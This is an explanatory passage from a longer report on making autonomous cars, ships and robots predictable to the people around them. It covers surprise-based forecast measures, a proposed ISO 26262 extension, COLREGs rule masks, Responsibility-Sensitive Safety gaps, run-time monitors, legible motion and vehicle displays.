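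A forecasting model uses the past few seconds of traffic to assign a probability to each path a car might take in the next few. Its error can be measured as the distance in metres between the predicted and actual paths, or by how low a probability it gave the path the car took. Developers often have a model predict several paths and count only the error of the closest. This is a fair way to test a model, but it would make a car look too predictable, because a pedestrian has to act before knowing which of the predicted paths is right.

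Surprise is also hard to compare between scenes. At a junction with a hundred equally likely paths, each path has a surprise of 6.6 bits, though none is unusual. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts surprise into a tail probability, the chance that a path drawn from the model would be at least as surprising as the observed one. In the pedestrian example, before the update, that probability is 100% for yielding, 20% for slowing and 5% for accelerating. At the junction, it is 100% for every path.

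### Asking people to forecast

The most direct evidence of predictability comes from asking people what will happen next. Mica Endsley developed a method of this kind to study pilots. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a random moment and asks participants about the situation. Scarì and colleagues describe how robotics researchers have adapted the idea. Participants predict a robot's next movement, say how confident they are, and then rate how surprising the real movement was.

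Unlike freezing a simulator, pausing a recorded scene doesn't interrupt the driving that the experimenter wants to study, because the viewer isn't driving. An assessor could play a clip filmed from the kerb, pause it before the car yields or fails to yield, and ask each viewer to divide 100 points among yielding, slowing and accelerating. The assessor would then convert the points to probabilities, play the rest of the clip, and score the probability the viewer gave to the action the car took. Each action should get at least one point, because the surprise is infinite if an action with no points happens.

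The assessor should calculate each viewer's surprise before averaging. Suppose half of the viewers give yielding a probability of 0.95 and the other half give it 0.05. The pooled forecast is 0.5, which gives a surprise of one bit when the car yields. The viewers' individual surprise averages 2.2 bits, because half of them were almost certain that the car would not yield. Those viewers might all be cyclists, or visitors from another city, and the pooled figure would hide how badly that group predicted the car.

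The pause must come while the viewer could still do something. Shinde and colleagues express this as a condition on the time *t*θ at which the observer first gives the car's true intention a probability of at least θ:

*t*θ ≤ *t*decision − Δ*t*response

Suppose a pedestrian has to commit herself three seconds into the clip and needs 1.5 seconds to respond. If the threshold is 90% confidence, she must reach it within the first 1.5 seconds. If she takes two seconds, the car fails, even though she guessed correctly before it stopped. An assessor can estimate when most viewers reach the threshold by pausing the same clip at a different point for each of several groups.

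People watching a recording have nothing at stake, can't influence the car, and may pay more attention than someone crossing a road with a child. Researchers have to let people interact with the car to study how stakes, distraction and influence over the car affect the results.

### The 2025 framework and its merging experiment

Scarì and colleagues used four measures in their merging experiment, one for each domain of their framework for evaluating interaction-aware controllers. The domains are the effect on the human driver, the driver's perception of the car (including its legibility), the effort the interaction demands, and the car's ability (including its similarity to human movement). Under the framework, researchers should consider every domain but can choose their own measures.

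In the experiment, 20 people, in pairs, used a virtual-reality simulator. Each did 40 merges. They believed they were always driving against each other, but in half of the merges the other car was automated. The cars had different colours so that participants could describe them separately afterwards.

There were 14 collisions, 3 between two human drivers and 11 with the automated car. These rates, about 1% and 3% of trials, were not significantly different. By the usual measures, the controller merged about as well as a person. But drivers looked significantly longer at the automated car, whether they were merging or already on the motorway, and they felt safe less often at the end of the merge. Of the 20 participants, 13 noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, and one complained of the automated car's "abrupt speed changes".

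In response, five of those 13 people said they took the initiative, for instance by speeding up to get ahead of the car, while seven said they became more cautious. An unpredictable car can therefore make the people around it less predictable.

The experiment measured looking time, which reflects effort, rather than drivers' forecasts. A driver may watch a car for longer because it is moving oddly or because it is nearer. The simulator had no rear-view mirrors, so participants had to turn their heads. Most of them were students or researchers at the same university. With only 14 collisions, even a threefold difference in the collision rate could easily be missed. Scarì and colleagues left the collisions out of their later analysis, which was reasonable because they wanted to study typical merges, but an assessor of predictability would want to know what each driver expected just before the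 crash.

### A proposal for ISO 26262

Shinde and colleagues want to bring measures like these into ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. The standard rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. The last factor, controllability, ranges from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control), but a driverless car has no driver whose ability to avoid harm could be rated.

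Their June 2026 proposal uses two kinds of evidence in place of the driver. Transferability is the car's ability to hand over to a fallback system and reach a safe state in time. Predictability is how well the people around the car can anticipate its behaviour before they have to commit to a response. Each has four classes, T0 to T3 and P0 to P3, where 0 is the best.

An independent monitor would assess a car's predictability using four measures. The first is the tail probability described above. The second is how clearly the car's movement indicates one manoeuvre rather than several. The third is whether the car's signals agree with its movement, for example how long the indicator flashes before a lane change. The fourth is the number of unexplained abrupt movements. The worst result determines the class, so a car with perfect signals and erratic braking gets the class for its braking.

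To combine the two kinds of evidence, Shinde and colleagues use

*C* = min(3, *T* + penalty)

where the penalty is 0 for P0 or P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. A car with the best fallback (T0) and the worst predictability (P3) therefore gets C2. This seems too generous. An excellent fallback system does nothing for a cyclist who swerves because a fully working car has done something strange. Shinde and colleagues call their rule illustrative and mention a stricter alternative, which takes the worse of the two classes and would give this car C3.

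The channel for clarity of intention measures how concentrated the observer's probabilities are, but not whether they favour the right manoeuvre. If a car's movement convinces everyone that it will yield, but it then accelerates, its clarity score is excellent until that moment. The timing condition given earlier for paused clips corrects this because it uses the probability of the car's true intention. An assessor should therefore never report the clarity score alone.

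Shinde and colleagues report no experiments, but they recommend studies with human observers. They leave the thresholds for each channel to whoever calibrates it for a particular place and type of observer. They offer their proposal as a supplement to the existing standard, and say that a good predictability class should not reduce safety requirements elsewhere in a safety case.

### How a good score can mislead

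A forecasting model may predict behavior that people nearby cannot. Suppose a model has learned from fleet data that a certain car often brakes hard under overhanging branches. It assigns a hard stop there a probability of 0.9, while the driver behind assigns it 0.02. The surprise of the stop is then 0.15 bits under the model's forecast and 5.6 bits under the driver's. A model that uses position data from overhead has a similar advantage over a child whose view is blocked by a parked van.

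Retraining the forecasting model after every fleet update makes this worse, because the model adapts before pedestrians do. In the example of the yielding vehicle, the measurement after the update would be 1.49 bits, while pedestrians were experiencing 2.0. A company could keep an old copy of the model to stand in for people who haven't yet noticed the change. It should also give the model and a group of people the same clips from time to time, to check that their forecasts still agree.

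Averages can hide rare and dangerous surprises. Suppose one car surprises observers by 0.9 bits in every encounter, while another surprises them by 0.3 bits in 999 encounters out of 1,000 and by 10 bits in the last. The second car has the lower average, about 0.31 bits, but over a million encounters it does a thousand things that observers had thought very unlikely. Surprise is also not a measure of harm, since an unexpected stop for a pedestrian may be as surprising as an unexpected acceleration towards her. An assessor should therefore count the large surprises separately and record what each could have led to.

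Human traffic is a poor standard in some respects, because a car that copied rolling stops, or a ship that copied the passing distances in the Norwegian tracks, would score well. Shinde and colleagues warn that human data may contain unsafe habits, and they treat a departure from it as something to explain, not as a fault. An assessor should therefore score how expected an action was separately from how safe it was.

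The same separation helps with emergencies. If a child runs into the road from behind a van, the car should brake as hard as it can, and the driver behind may be surprised. Shinde and colleagues would not count this stop as an unexplained abrupt movement if it had an observable or validated explanation. That is reasonable, but a recording from the car's sensors could validate an explanation that the driver behind never saw. The stop was right but still surprising. If the monitor leaves it out entirely, the developer may never ask whether the car could have slowed down a little earlier as it approached the van.

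Any of these scores becomes weaker evidence once a developer trains the car to improve it. Shinde and colleagues warn that a policy trained to make the car's intended movements clear may commit it too early to a manoeuvre that is hard to abandon. They add that a measure used in training cannot also serve as independent proof of safety. An outside assessor could use a different forecasting model from the developer's, but if both models were trained on the same recordings, they may make the same mistakes. A car is less likely to score well by accident against forecasts from people who played no part in its training.

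## Keeping learned behaviour within agreed limits

Comparing people's forecasts with what a policy does shows which of its actions surprise them, but only after the policy has been trained. Developers can also set limits before training and let the policy learn within them. These limits can be traffic rules, a minimum distance from others, a monitor that takes over in danger, or a penalty for behaving unlike a person. A machine that is provably lawful or safe may still be hard for people to predict.

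### From a traffic rule to a formula

Software can check a traffic rule only if every term in it has a definite meaning. Temporal logic helps because it can express when something must happen as well as what. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, wrote the COLREGs' main encounter rules this way. With their time settings filled in, the rule for a ship that must give way in a crossing is

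G [ *persistent crossing* → ( F[0, 130] *starboard turn* ∧ F[60, 200] ¬*collision possible* ) ]

G means that the statement in brackets holds at every moment. The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". F[0, 130] means "at some moment in the next 130 seconds". So whenever a crossing is going to persist, the ship must turn to starboard within 130 seconds, and the two ships must be off a collision course at some moment between 60 and 200 seconds.

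In the formula, a crossing means that the other ship is to starboard, is heading across this ship's bow, and would collide with it if both kept their course and speed. The crossing is persistent if it would last for 60 seconds. A starboard turn must be at least 20 degrees, which quantifies the COLREGs' requirement for a change that is "readily apparent". Six five-degree turns spread over ten minutes would not meet this requirement.

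Some of the original rule is lost when it is formalised. Under Rule 13, an overtaking ship must keep clear until it is finally past, but in the formal version its duty ends as soon as the ships are no longer on course to collide. The time settings can also differ from local practice. Krasowski and Althoff's check for a possible collision looks 420 seconds ahead. If a ship responds only then, it starts to give way about seven minutes before the ships would meet, whereas ships in the Norwegian tracks acted an average of 18 to 20 minutes before their closest approach. An officer used to those waters might spend ten minutes wondering whether the autonomous ship had detected hers. However, an assessor can see the 420-second setting and ask for a longer one.

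### Removing unlawful actions from the policy's choices

Krasowski and Althoff then used the formulas to restrict reinforcement learning. Their policy chooses among about 50 actions, most of them combinations of a turning rate and an acceleration. When no rule applies, it can choose any ordinary action. When its ship must give way in a crossing, the software first discards every action that would not turn the ship at least 20 degrees to starboard within 40 seconds. It then simulates the remaining turns in 40-second stages, for up to 200 seconds. A manoeuvre passes if the two ships never overlap and are not on course to collide when the simulation ends. A technique called action masking limits the policy to the manoeuvres that pass.

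Only two of the available turning rates are large enough, and they change the ship's heading by about 28 or 41 degrees in the first 40 seconds. When the ship has to stand on, the mask allows it only to hold course and speed. Training therefore has little influence over the behaviour that officers on other ships rely on most.

Krasowski and Althoff compared this policy with two others, one of which lost points for behaviour that the COLREGs discourage. They also tried adding the mask to those two after training. These are the results for the test encounters they constructed:

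| Training | Mask during test | Reached goal | Collided | Rule violations per run | Time under emergency controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule penalty | No | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | – |
| Rule penalty | No | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | – |
| No rule penalty | Yes | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 10.1% |
| Rule penalty | Yes | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 10.0% |
| With the mask | Yes | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 6.2% |

The penalty reduced violations only slightly, because a policy can incur a penalty and make up for it elsewhere in the score. Adding the mask after training removed the violations but roughly halved the share of runs that reached the goal, probably because it led the ships into situations they had seldom met in training. In 49 easier encounters taken from real traffic off the US coast, adding the mask after training lowered that share by only a few percentage points.

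The proof covers compliance with the formulas for two power-driven ships on the open sea, with no obstacles or traffic lanes, and assumes that the software knows the other ship's position and speed exactly. When the software checks a give-way manoeuvre, it assumes that the other ship will hold its course and speed. The proof means little for emergencies, because the COLREGs do not define how to minimise the risk, so whatever the emergency controller does counts as the required manoeuvre.

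Krasowski and Althoff observed no collisions in 600 constructed encounters and 49 recorded ones when the ship used the mask, but they did not prove that none can happen. At 95% confidence, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.5% in constructed encounters and about 6% in recorded ones. They also did not ask any officers to predict what the ship would do. The large early turn should help an officer do so, but that is an inference from the rules.

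A ship may not need a learned policy for this task. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated ships that follow hand-written rules and plan waypoints likely to comply with the COLREGs. Compliance is no longer guaranteed, but the method needs less computation. When all the traffic was made up of these ships, none collided and about 97% reached their goals. The encounters differed from those in the 2024 study, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

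### Training on the encounters that go wrong

Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, leave the policy free to choose any action and train it on the encounters it handles worst. They use a form of temporal logic that measures how far a manoeuvre satisfies or breaks a rule. During training, a search program varies the other ship's movements within the rules until the policy breaks one. These encounters then go into the training set.

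In ordinary simulated encounters where a give-way rule applied, compliance rose from 78% to about 90%. In encounters chosen to provoke violations, it rose from 36% to about 72%. But the share of ships that reached their goal in the ordinary runs fell from 75% to about 45%, which would make the policy too unreliable for carrying cargo.

The improvement also looks smaller over whole voyages. The retrained ships got into encounters governed by these rules in 33% to 38% of runs, up from 21% before retraining, so the share of all runs with a violation fell only from 4.3% to about 3.5%. Officers on other ships would find that a retrained ship usually gives way correctly, but they could not be sure that it would in any given encounter.

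### More than two ships

The COLREGs assign duties between pairs of ships, and those duties can conflict. If one ship is overtaking an autonomous ship while another is crossing from starboard, the autonomous ship must hold its course for the first and turn for the second. Krasowski and Althoff left such cases out because the COLREGs have no rule for which duty comes first.

*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that regulators publish a partial ranking of legal concerns. For example, avoiding a collision might rank above two other duties that are not ranked against each other. For each encounter, the software turns the ranking into a game and looks for Nash equilibria among the ships' manoeuvres. A manufacturer can add its own preferences, such as saving fuel. Lercher and colleagues prove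 that these can remove equilibria but never create them.

A public ranking of the rules helps keep behaviour predictable when preferences are updated. In an ordinary scoring function, changing one weight may produce a manoeuvre that nobody has seen before. With the ranking in place, an update to the manufacturer's preferences could only narrow the set of equilibria that the ranking already allowed. In seven simulated encounters with up to four ships, Lercher and colleagues showed that each rule violation was either forced by the ranking or unavoidable with the manoeuvres available. An investigator could use such an explanation after the event, but an officer on the bridge, who isn't running the other ships' software, still has to guess which equilibrium those ships will follow.

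### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known formal limits for road vehicles come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) describes RSS, which aims to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on all sides cannot escape if another car swerves into it.

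Its rule for following another car sets a minimum gap:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

Here *v* is the following car's speed and *u* the leader's. The follower takes time *ρ* to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* in the meantime, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The leader brakes at *B* at most. The first two terms are the distance that the follower covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the leader's. (If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.)

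Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The gap must be at least 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. The cars travel that far in about two seconds, so with these values the minimum gap matches the Highway Code's two-second rule.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification study, describes a rule that lets a car accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits while it has a safe gap. Once the gap is too small, the car must carry out a predefined "proper response". The rule applies to any driving policy, learned or not, so a developer can retrain the policy without rewriting the rule.

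Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS as a set of rules mathematically proven to prevent collisions if followed. The guarantee assumes limits on how hard each car brakes. It no longer holds if the car in front brakes at 9 m/s² when the formula allows for 8, or if the car behind is on ice and can manage only 1 m/s² instead of 4. The guarantee also assumes that the car behind measures the gap and both speeds correctly.

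### When another driver takes the gap

A driver in the next lane may see a 40-metre gap as room to change lanes. If she pulls in 20 metres ahead of the automated car, at the same speed of 20 metres per second, the automated car is too close, because the required gap is still 40 metres. Under RSS, the automated car would not normally be at fault, but it must brake at 4 metres per second squared or more until the gap is safe again.

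If the other car keeps its speed, this takes about 0.9 seconds of braking and slows the automated car by about 8 miles per hour. The required gap shrinks as the automated car slows, so it doesn't have to fall back the full 40 metres. But a driver behind sees firm braking although nothing ahead has slowed. A human driver would probably ease off the accelerator instead. Slowing at 1 metre per second squared would also restore a safe gap, in about three seconds, but during that time the automated car would not be guaranteed to avoid hitting the other car if it braked hard.

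In busy traffic this could happen every few minutes. A developer could shorten the gap by assuming that leaders brake less hard. With *B* = 6, the gap falls to 32 metres and fewer people cut in, but the guarantee no longer covers a leader that brakes at 8. One aim of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues was to avoid overly defensive driving, which they said "inevitably would confuse other human drivers". Everyone can see in their formula which number makes the car cautious, so its caution is easier to discuss, but the formula does not measure how cautious other drivers expect the car to be.

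### Agreeing on the assumptions

The values of *a*, *b* and *B* are assumptions about what cars and drivers do. If each developer chooses its own values, two cars that both follow RSS may keep very different gaps. IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the engineering standards body IEEE, addresses part of this problem. For a set of driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a developer must consider in a safety model such as RSS. One assumption might be that the car ahead can brake up to some maximum rate.

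IEEE 3321, a recommended practice published in April 2025, helps developers apply the standard. They first identify the relevant scenarios and road users. They then decide which assumptions apply and update them as the scene changes, for instance when a parked car begins to pull out. Finally, they find and validate values or ranges for each assumption.

An amendment, IEEE 2846a, adds scenarios and road users. According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), the approved draft was on sale and the formal version was due over the summer. The working group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, but regulators sometimes attend as observers.

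IEEE states that neither 2846 nor 3321 guarantees the safety of the whole system, and 2846 leaves out errors in perception and prediction. Both documents focus on what the machine should expect of people and give much less guidance on what people can expect from it. A car could correctly allow for every cyclist who might swerve and still slow down in a way that no cyclist understands.

### Run-time assurance

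All these methods require somebody to state in advance what the policy should do in each kind of encounter. Run-time assurance, which requires less, pairs a learned controller that nobody can fully verify with a simpler system that can overrule it. ASTM International's standard F3269, first published in 2017, describes this architecture for aircraft. A monitor tracks the aircraft's state, and when that state meets a switching condition, control passes from the complex function, here the learned controller, to a backup that engineers have verified.

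The monitor must switch to the backup early enough for the backup to work. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second approaches a stationary lorry, and the backup can only brake. If the backup brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the monitor must switch at least 50 metres from the lorry; at 8 metres per second squared, 25 metres is enough. Switching at 50 metres will often interrupt a controller that was about to brake anyway. Switching at 25 metres avoids most of these needless interventions, but those that remain are emergency stops, which give the driver behind much less time to react.

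Krasowski and Althoff's emergency controller works in a similar way. Its monitor calculates everywhere the other ship could be over the next three minutes, assuming it can accelerate in any direction at up to 0.045 metres per second squared. After three minutes, the other ship could be anywhere within about 730 metres of where it would be if it kept its course and speed. If the autonomous ship's path enters the area the other ship could reach, the emergency controller takes over.

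An officer may be planning to pass 600 metres away, far enough that neither ship would need to manoeuvre. Three minutes before the ships pass, the monitor calculates that she could still turn into the autonomous ship's path, and the backup starts an evasive manoeuvre. If her ship is nearly dead ahead and coming towards it, the autonomous ship turns 90 degrees. The backup can also accelerate or brake five times as hard as the ordinary policy. The officer has seen the ship hold steady for half an hour, and its behaviour suddenly changes. She doesn't know that it has a second controller, and what she has seen of the first doesn't help her predict what the second will do.

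Returning control to the learned policy can surprise people too. If the monitor does this as soon as the danger falls just below its threshold, the policy may resume what it was doing and trigger the backup again. Engineers usually prevent this by requiring a larger margin for returning control than for switching to the backup. They can also choose a backup that other users already know. An uncrewed aircraft, for example, could fall back on the lost-link route that air traffic control already has.

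The guarantee holds if the monitor's sensors work, the switch comes in time, and the backup performs as engineers verified. These conditions don't depend on the learned controller, so a developer can retrain it without proving the backup safe again. But retraining may change how often the backup takes over. In Krasowski and Althoff's constructed encounters, the same backup was in control 6% of the time for the policy trained with the mask and 10% for the others. A developer should count the switches after every update, even if the monitor and backup have not changed.

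### Correcting the policy gently

A safety filter can adjust the learned action by the smallest amount that keeps the machine safe. Many filters use a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. For two boats, *h* could be the distance between them minus a minimum separation. The filter then requires

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*

so the boats may approach quickly when far apart but must approach more slowly as they get closer. With *k* = 0.1 per second, they may close at 10 metres per second when they have 100 metres to spare, but only at 2 metres per second when they have 20. To another user, this should look smoother than a sudden change of controller.

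The result depends on what the filter assumes about the other vessel. *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution For Simulated And Real-World Deployment Of Multi-Robot Marine Autonomy* (2026) describes a filter for real marine robots that assumes the other vessel will turn hard towards the robot at full speed. This is a sensible precaution when nobody knows what the other vessel will do. But if that vessel can do 5 metres per second and *k* is 0.1, the filter starts to push the robot away when they have 50 metres to spare, even if the other vessel is about to pass harmlessly, and the officer on that vessel may find the retreat very odd.

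*Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) reports that filters based on control barrier functions can eliminate collisions in situations that the international collision regulations (COLREGs) do not cover. However, the boats resolved their encounters more efficiently when they also had a behaviour based on the COLREGs. A filter prevents collisions but does not decide which boat gives way, so two filtered boats can both hesitate or both move aside in the same direction.

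### Learning to act like other ships

Another approach is to train the machine to do what a person would probably do. Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing collision avoidance in mixed waterborne transport*, developed such a method at Delft University of Technology. They used two weeks of ship tracks from the port of Rotterdam to identify 1,587 pairs of ships that might have been in conflict. A neural network compressed each encounter into a short list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted the lists into four patterns. In the first, ships kept to low speeds and nearly straight courses. In the second, they accelerated through the encounter. In the third, they adjusted gradually, and in the fourth, they made large changes near their closest point to each other.

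A second network uses five minutes of movement to predict which pattern an encounter will follow, and a third uses that prediction to forecast both ships' paths. The autonomous ship uses the forecast of its own path as its plan, so its planned route is the one a human-operated ship with the same recent track would probably take. A separate planner adjusts the path if the ships would pass too close.

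The pattern classifier was right about 85% of the time on validation data. Knowing the pattern didn't improve ten-minute forecasts, and a simpler network did slightly better on them. Over 20 minutes, however, knowing the pattern reduced the mean squared error by 40% compared with the best alternative. In a simulated crossing with a model tugboat, the planner increased the closest predicted distance from about 22 to 25 metres.

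The patterns may be less relevant to avoiding collisions than their names suggest. In all four, ships were on course to pass an average of roughly 2.5 nautical miles apart or more, further than the 2 miles the Nautical Institute advises in the open sea, so many of these pairs probably needed no avoiding action. The number of patterns was also partly a matter of judgement, since one of the three statistical measures pointed to two. The fourth pattern is common enough to predict, but it looks like a late reaction to danger, so it would be a poor one to copy.

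Song and colleagues argue that crews of other ships are less likely to misread an autonomous ship that follows familiar paths. That is plausible, but they report no trial in which navigators watched the ship and predicted its next move. The method also comes with no proof of safety or of compliance with the COLREGs.

### Rewarding regular behaviour

A simpler way to encourage regular behaviour is to subtract points for entropy, the average unpredictability of the policy's own actions. The policy then learns to do the same thing in similar situations. But a ship that always turns to port in head-on meetings also has zero entropy, even though other crews expect it to turn to starboard. To make a policy predictable to people, designers have to base the penalty on people's forecasts instead.

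The ship in the earlier example loses six points for passing astern of another but only one for crossing ahead. If officers expect ships to pass astern with probability 0.95 and to cross ahead with probability 0.05, passing astern has a surprise of 0.07 bits and crossing ahead has a surprise of 4.32 bits. An entropy penalty would make no difference, because always crossing ahead is as regular as always passing astern. A penalty of 1.2 points per bit of surprise would deduct 5.1 more points for crossing ahead than for passing astern, just enough to make the ship pass astern.

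The same penalty could be dangerous in an emergency. Suppose that a ship can avoid a collision only by a manoeuvre with a surprise of 10 bits, which now carries a penalty of 12 points. If the penalty for a collision is 100 points, the ship will not make the manoeuvre until the risk of collision exceeds 12%. A developer could raise the collision penalty, but the ship would still accept some risk of collision to avoid a surprising manoeuvre. It is safer to use the surprise penalty only to choose among actions that a mask or monitor has already allowed, so that lower surprise can never offset a collision.

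## Showing other users what the system will do

A ship that gives way at six miles in one encounter and at four in the next is hard to predict from experience. But if it announces where it will turn, an officer on a nearby ship can plan around that point without knowing how it makes decisions. An adaptive system can stay predictable by announcing its actions if the people affected understand the announcement and receive it in time to respond, and the system then does what it announced.

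### Movement as a signal

Suppose an autonomous car travelling at 30 miles per hour is going to stop for a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. It can brake immediately at about 2.2 metres per second squared, or wait and brake at 6 metres per second squared. If it waits, it holds its speed for the first 25 metres, and for nearly two seconds the pedestrian can't tell whether it will stop. Braking early makes the passenger's trip slightly longer but lets the pedestrian see right away that the car is stopping.

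*Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviews 620 publications on how automated vehicles communicate with people outside them. Pedestrians still get most of their information from seeing a vehicle slow, stop or edge forward. Trials with a hidden driver suggest that these cues work much the same way when a car appears to have no driver. At sea, Rule 8 already requires turns large enough for another ship to notice, which makes movement a signal there too.

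### Planning legible movement

To make movement legible, engineers can add a term for it to the planner's score. One suitable planner is model predictive control, which repeatedly simulates the next few seconds, picks the best path, carries out its first step and then plans again. Its cost might be

*J* = *a*₁*J*(function) + *a*₂*J*(legibility)

The first term covers safety and progress. The second term is lower when the robot's movement would make an observer more confident of its true intention, and early steps count most. The weights *a*₁ and *a*₂ set how much efficiency the robot gives up to make its intention clear.

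The planner also needs a model of the observer. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis model an observer who assigns each possible intention *g* a probability proportional to exp(−*C*(*g*)/λ), where *C*(*g*) is the cost of the observed movement if *g* were the intention and λ represents inattention. If the costs of passing left and right are 2 and 3, an observer with λ = 1 assigns "left" a probability of 73%. With λ = 5, that falls to 55%, so a distracted person needs a more obvious movement.

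Planning a whole legible path can be too slow when the other party keeps moving. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that helps people with motor impairments reach for objects, and it scores one action at a time instead. The score is the natural logarithm of the action's probability under the intended goal divided by its probability under the most easily confused alternative. An action three times as probable under the intended goal scores 1.1, and one that fits both goals equally well scores zero.

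Exaggerated movement wastes time when the intention is already obvious. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues therefore freeze a learned policy and train small add-on networks to adjust its output. They trained one on the most legible fifth of 200 simulated demonstrations and another on the most efficient fifth. The software draws an ellipse between the robot and its goal, and uses the legible style only if another goal lies inside it. A developer could add such a module without retraining the underlying policy. But the researchers scored paths by their length and their distance from the wrong goal, and these measures don't show that people understood the robot's intention sooner.

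### The hallway experiment

Goyal and colleagues tested legible movement on people who had to get past the robot. Forty-five participants walked back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, putting stickers on a pad at each end, while a wheeled robot travelled the other way. The robot used five versions of its planner with each person, in varying order. They then repeated the experiment with three of the versions and 45 new people, who had to listen to a recorded passage and answer questions about it on a phone as they walked.

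A pass was comfortable if the centres of the person and robot stayed at least 0.8 metres apart. The table shows how long before their closest approach the two got on course for a comfortable pass and stayed on course.

| What the robot signalled | Attentive people (seconds) | Distracted people (seconds) | Competence rating by attentive people (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passing side already emerging from both parties' movement | 1.63 | 2.35 | 5.75 |
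| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 | 1.78 | 5.66 |
| A side chosen at random beforehand | 1.22 | – | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 | 0.81 | 5.05 |
| Its destination | 0.08 | – | 4.62 |

*Source: Goyal and colleagues.*

Signalling the destination didn't help, because everyone already knew the robot was going to the other end of the hallway. They needed to know which side it would take. Similarly, a pedestrian needs to know whether an automated car will yield at this crossing, and has little interest in its final destination.

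People in the experiment favoured one side, taking it in 69% of all encounters. The random-side robot broke this custom about half the time, yet the robot and the person still settled on a safe passing distance earlier than when the robot gave no signal. An early signal may therefore partly make up for breaking a convention, although people rated the random-side robot no more competent than the silent one.

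The researchers expected legible movement to help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence that it did. Distracted people still moved more smoothly around the first robot in the table than around the silent one, but their ratings of the robots did not differ significantly.

The timing results need some caution. Goyal and colleagues added this measure in an exploratory analysis, after people's own ratings of how quickly they could tell where the robot would go showed no significant difference. A robot that moves aside early also creates clearance even if the person hasn't understood where it is going. The first robot did 23% of the avoiding, compared with 14% for the silent one, so its better times are partly due to its moving aside more, in addition to any clearer communication.

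The result is even harder to apply to traffic. The robot moved at 0.33 metres per second. A car at 30 miles per hour is about 40 times faster and travels 22 metres in 1.63 seconds. The participants were mostly young university people who met one robot at a time, on cue from a gong, and had little to fear from a collision. A car also has less room to show its intention by moving sideways, because it has to stay in its lane. The experiment supports signalling the next manoeuvre instead of the destination, but it gives no usable figure for how early a car or ship must do so.

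### Displays on vehicles

Developers can supplement the cues from a vehicle's movement with lights, text, symbols or sounds. Waymo's cars have a rooftop dome that can show a symbol when a pedestrian is crossing, which may help a driver behind who can't see the pedestrian. Tran and colleagues found no widely deployed external displays on Baidu's and Pony.ai's robotaxis in China, which rely mainly on movement to signal what they will do.

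Researchers disagree about whether autonomous vehicles need displays to communicate with pedestrians. Displays usually do well in virtual-reality studies, but results from tests with physical prototypes are more mixed. Researchers agree more that the message should describe what the vehicle is doing ("Braking") rather than tell the pedestrian what to do ("Walk").

A virtual-reality experiment in *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding more displays can make pedestrians wait longer to cross. Forty-five people aged 20 to 28 crossed a street with two lanes of approaching automated cars, which travelled at 14.4 kilometres per hour with four seconds between cars in each lane. The experiment focused on cases where the cars in only one lane yielded. With no displays, people waited an average of 11.7 seconds before crossing. When only the cars in the near lane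 had displays, the average wait fell to 8.9 seconds with descriptions and 7.6 seconds with instructions. When the cars in both lanes had displays, it rose to between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds.

A longer wait may be sensible when two cars give different answers. The more serious finding concerns people who were misled. When cars in the far lane yielded and showed it, some people paid too little attention to cars in the near lane that weren't yielding. Instructions caused more of these misjudgements than descriptions did, even though participants rated instructions as more useful and satisfying. (Ye and colleagues counted people as misled if they looked and waited for less time than people usually did in comparison trials, so these were not collisions.)

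Pedestrians' preferences are therefore a poor guide to which display to fit. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) also reports that pedestrians liked displays, especially visual ones such as text, but pedestrians who like a message may still apply it to the wrong lane.

One response is to show fewer messages. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) describes a display that comes on or stays off depending on how the vehicle and pedestrian are cooperating. It cites evidence that displays are particularly helpful at low speed or when the vehicle's intention is unclear. Selective use would reduce clutter, but a dark display could mean that the car isn't yielding, that its movement is clear enough without a message, or that the display has failed.

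### Marking a vehicle as automated

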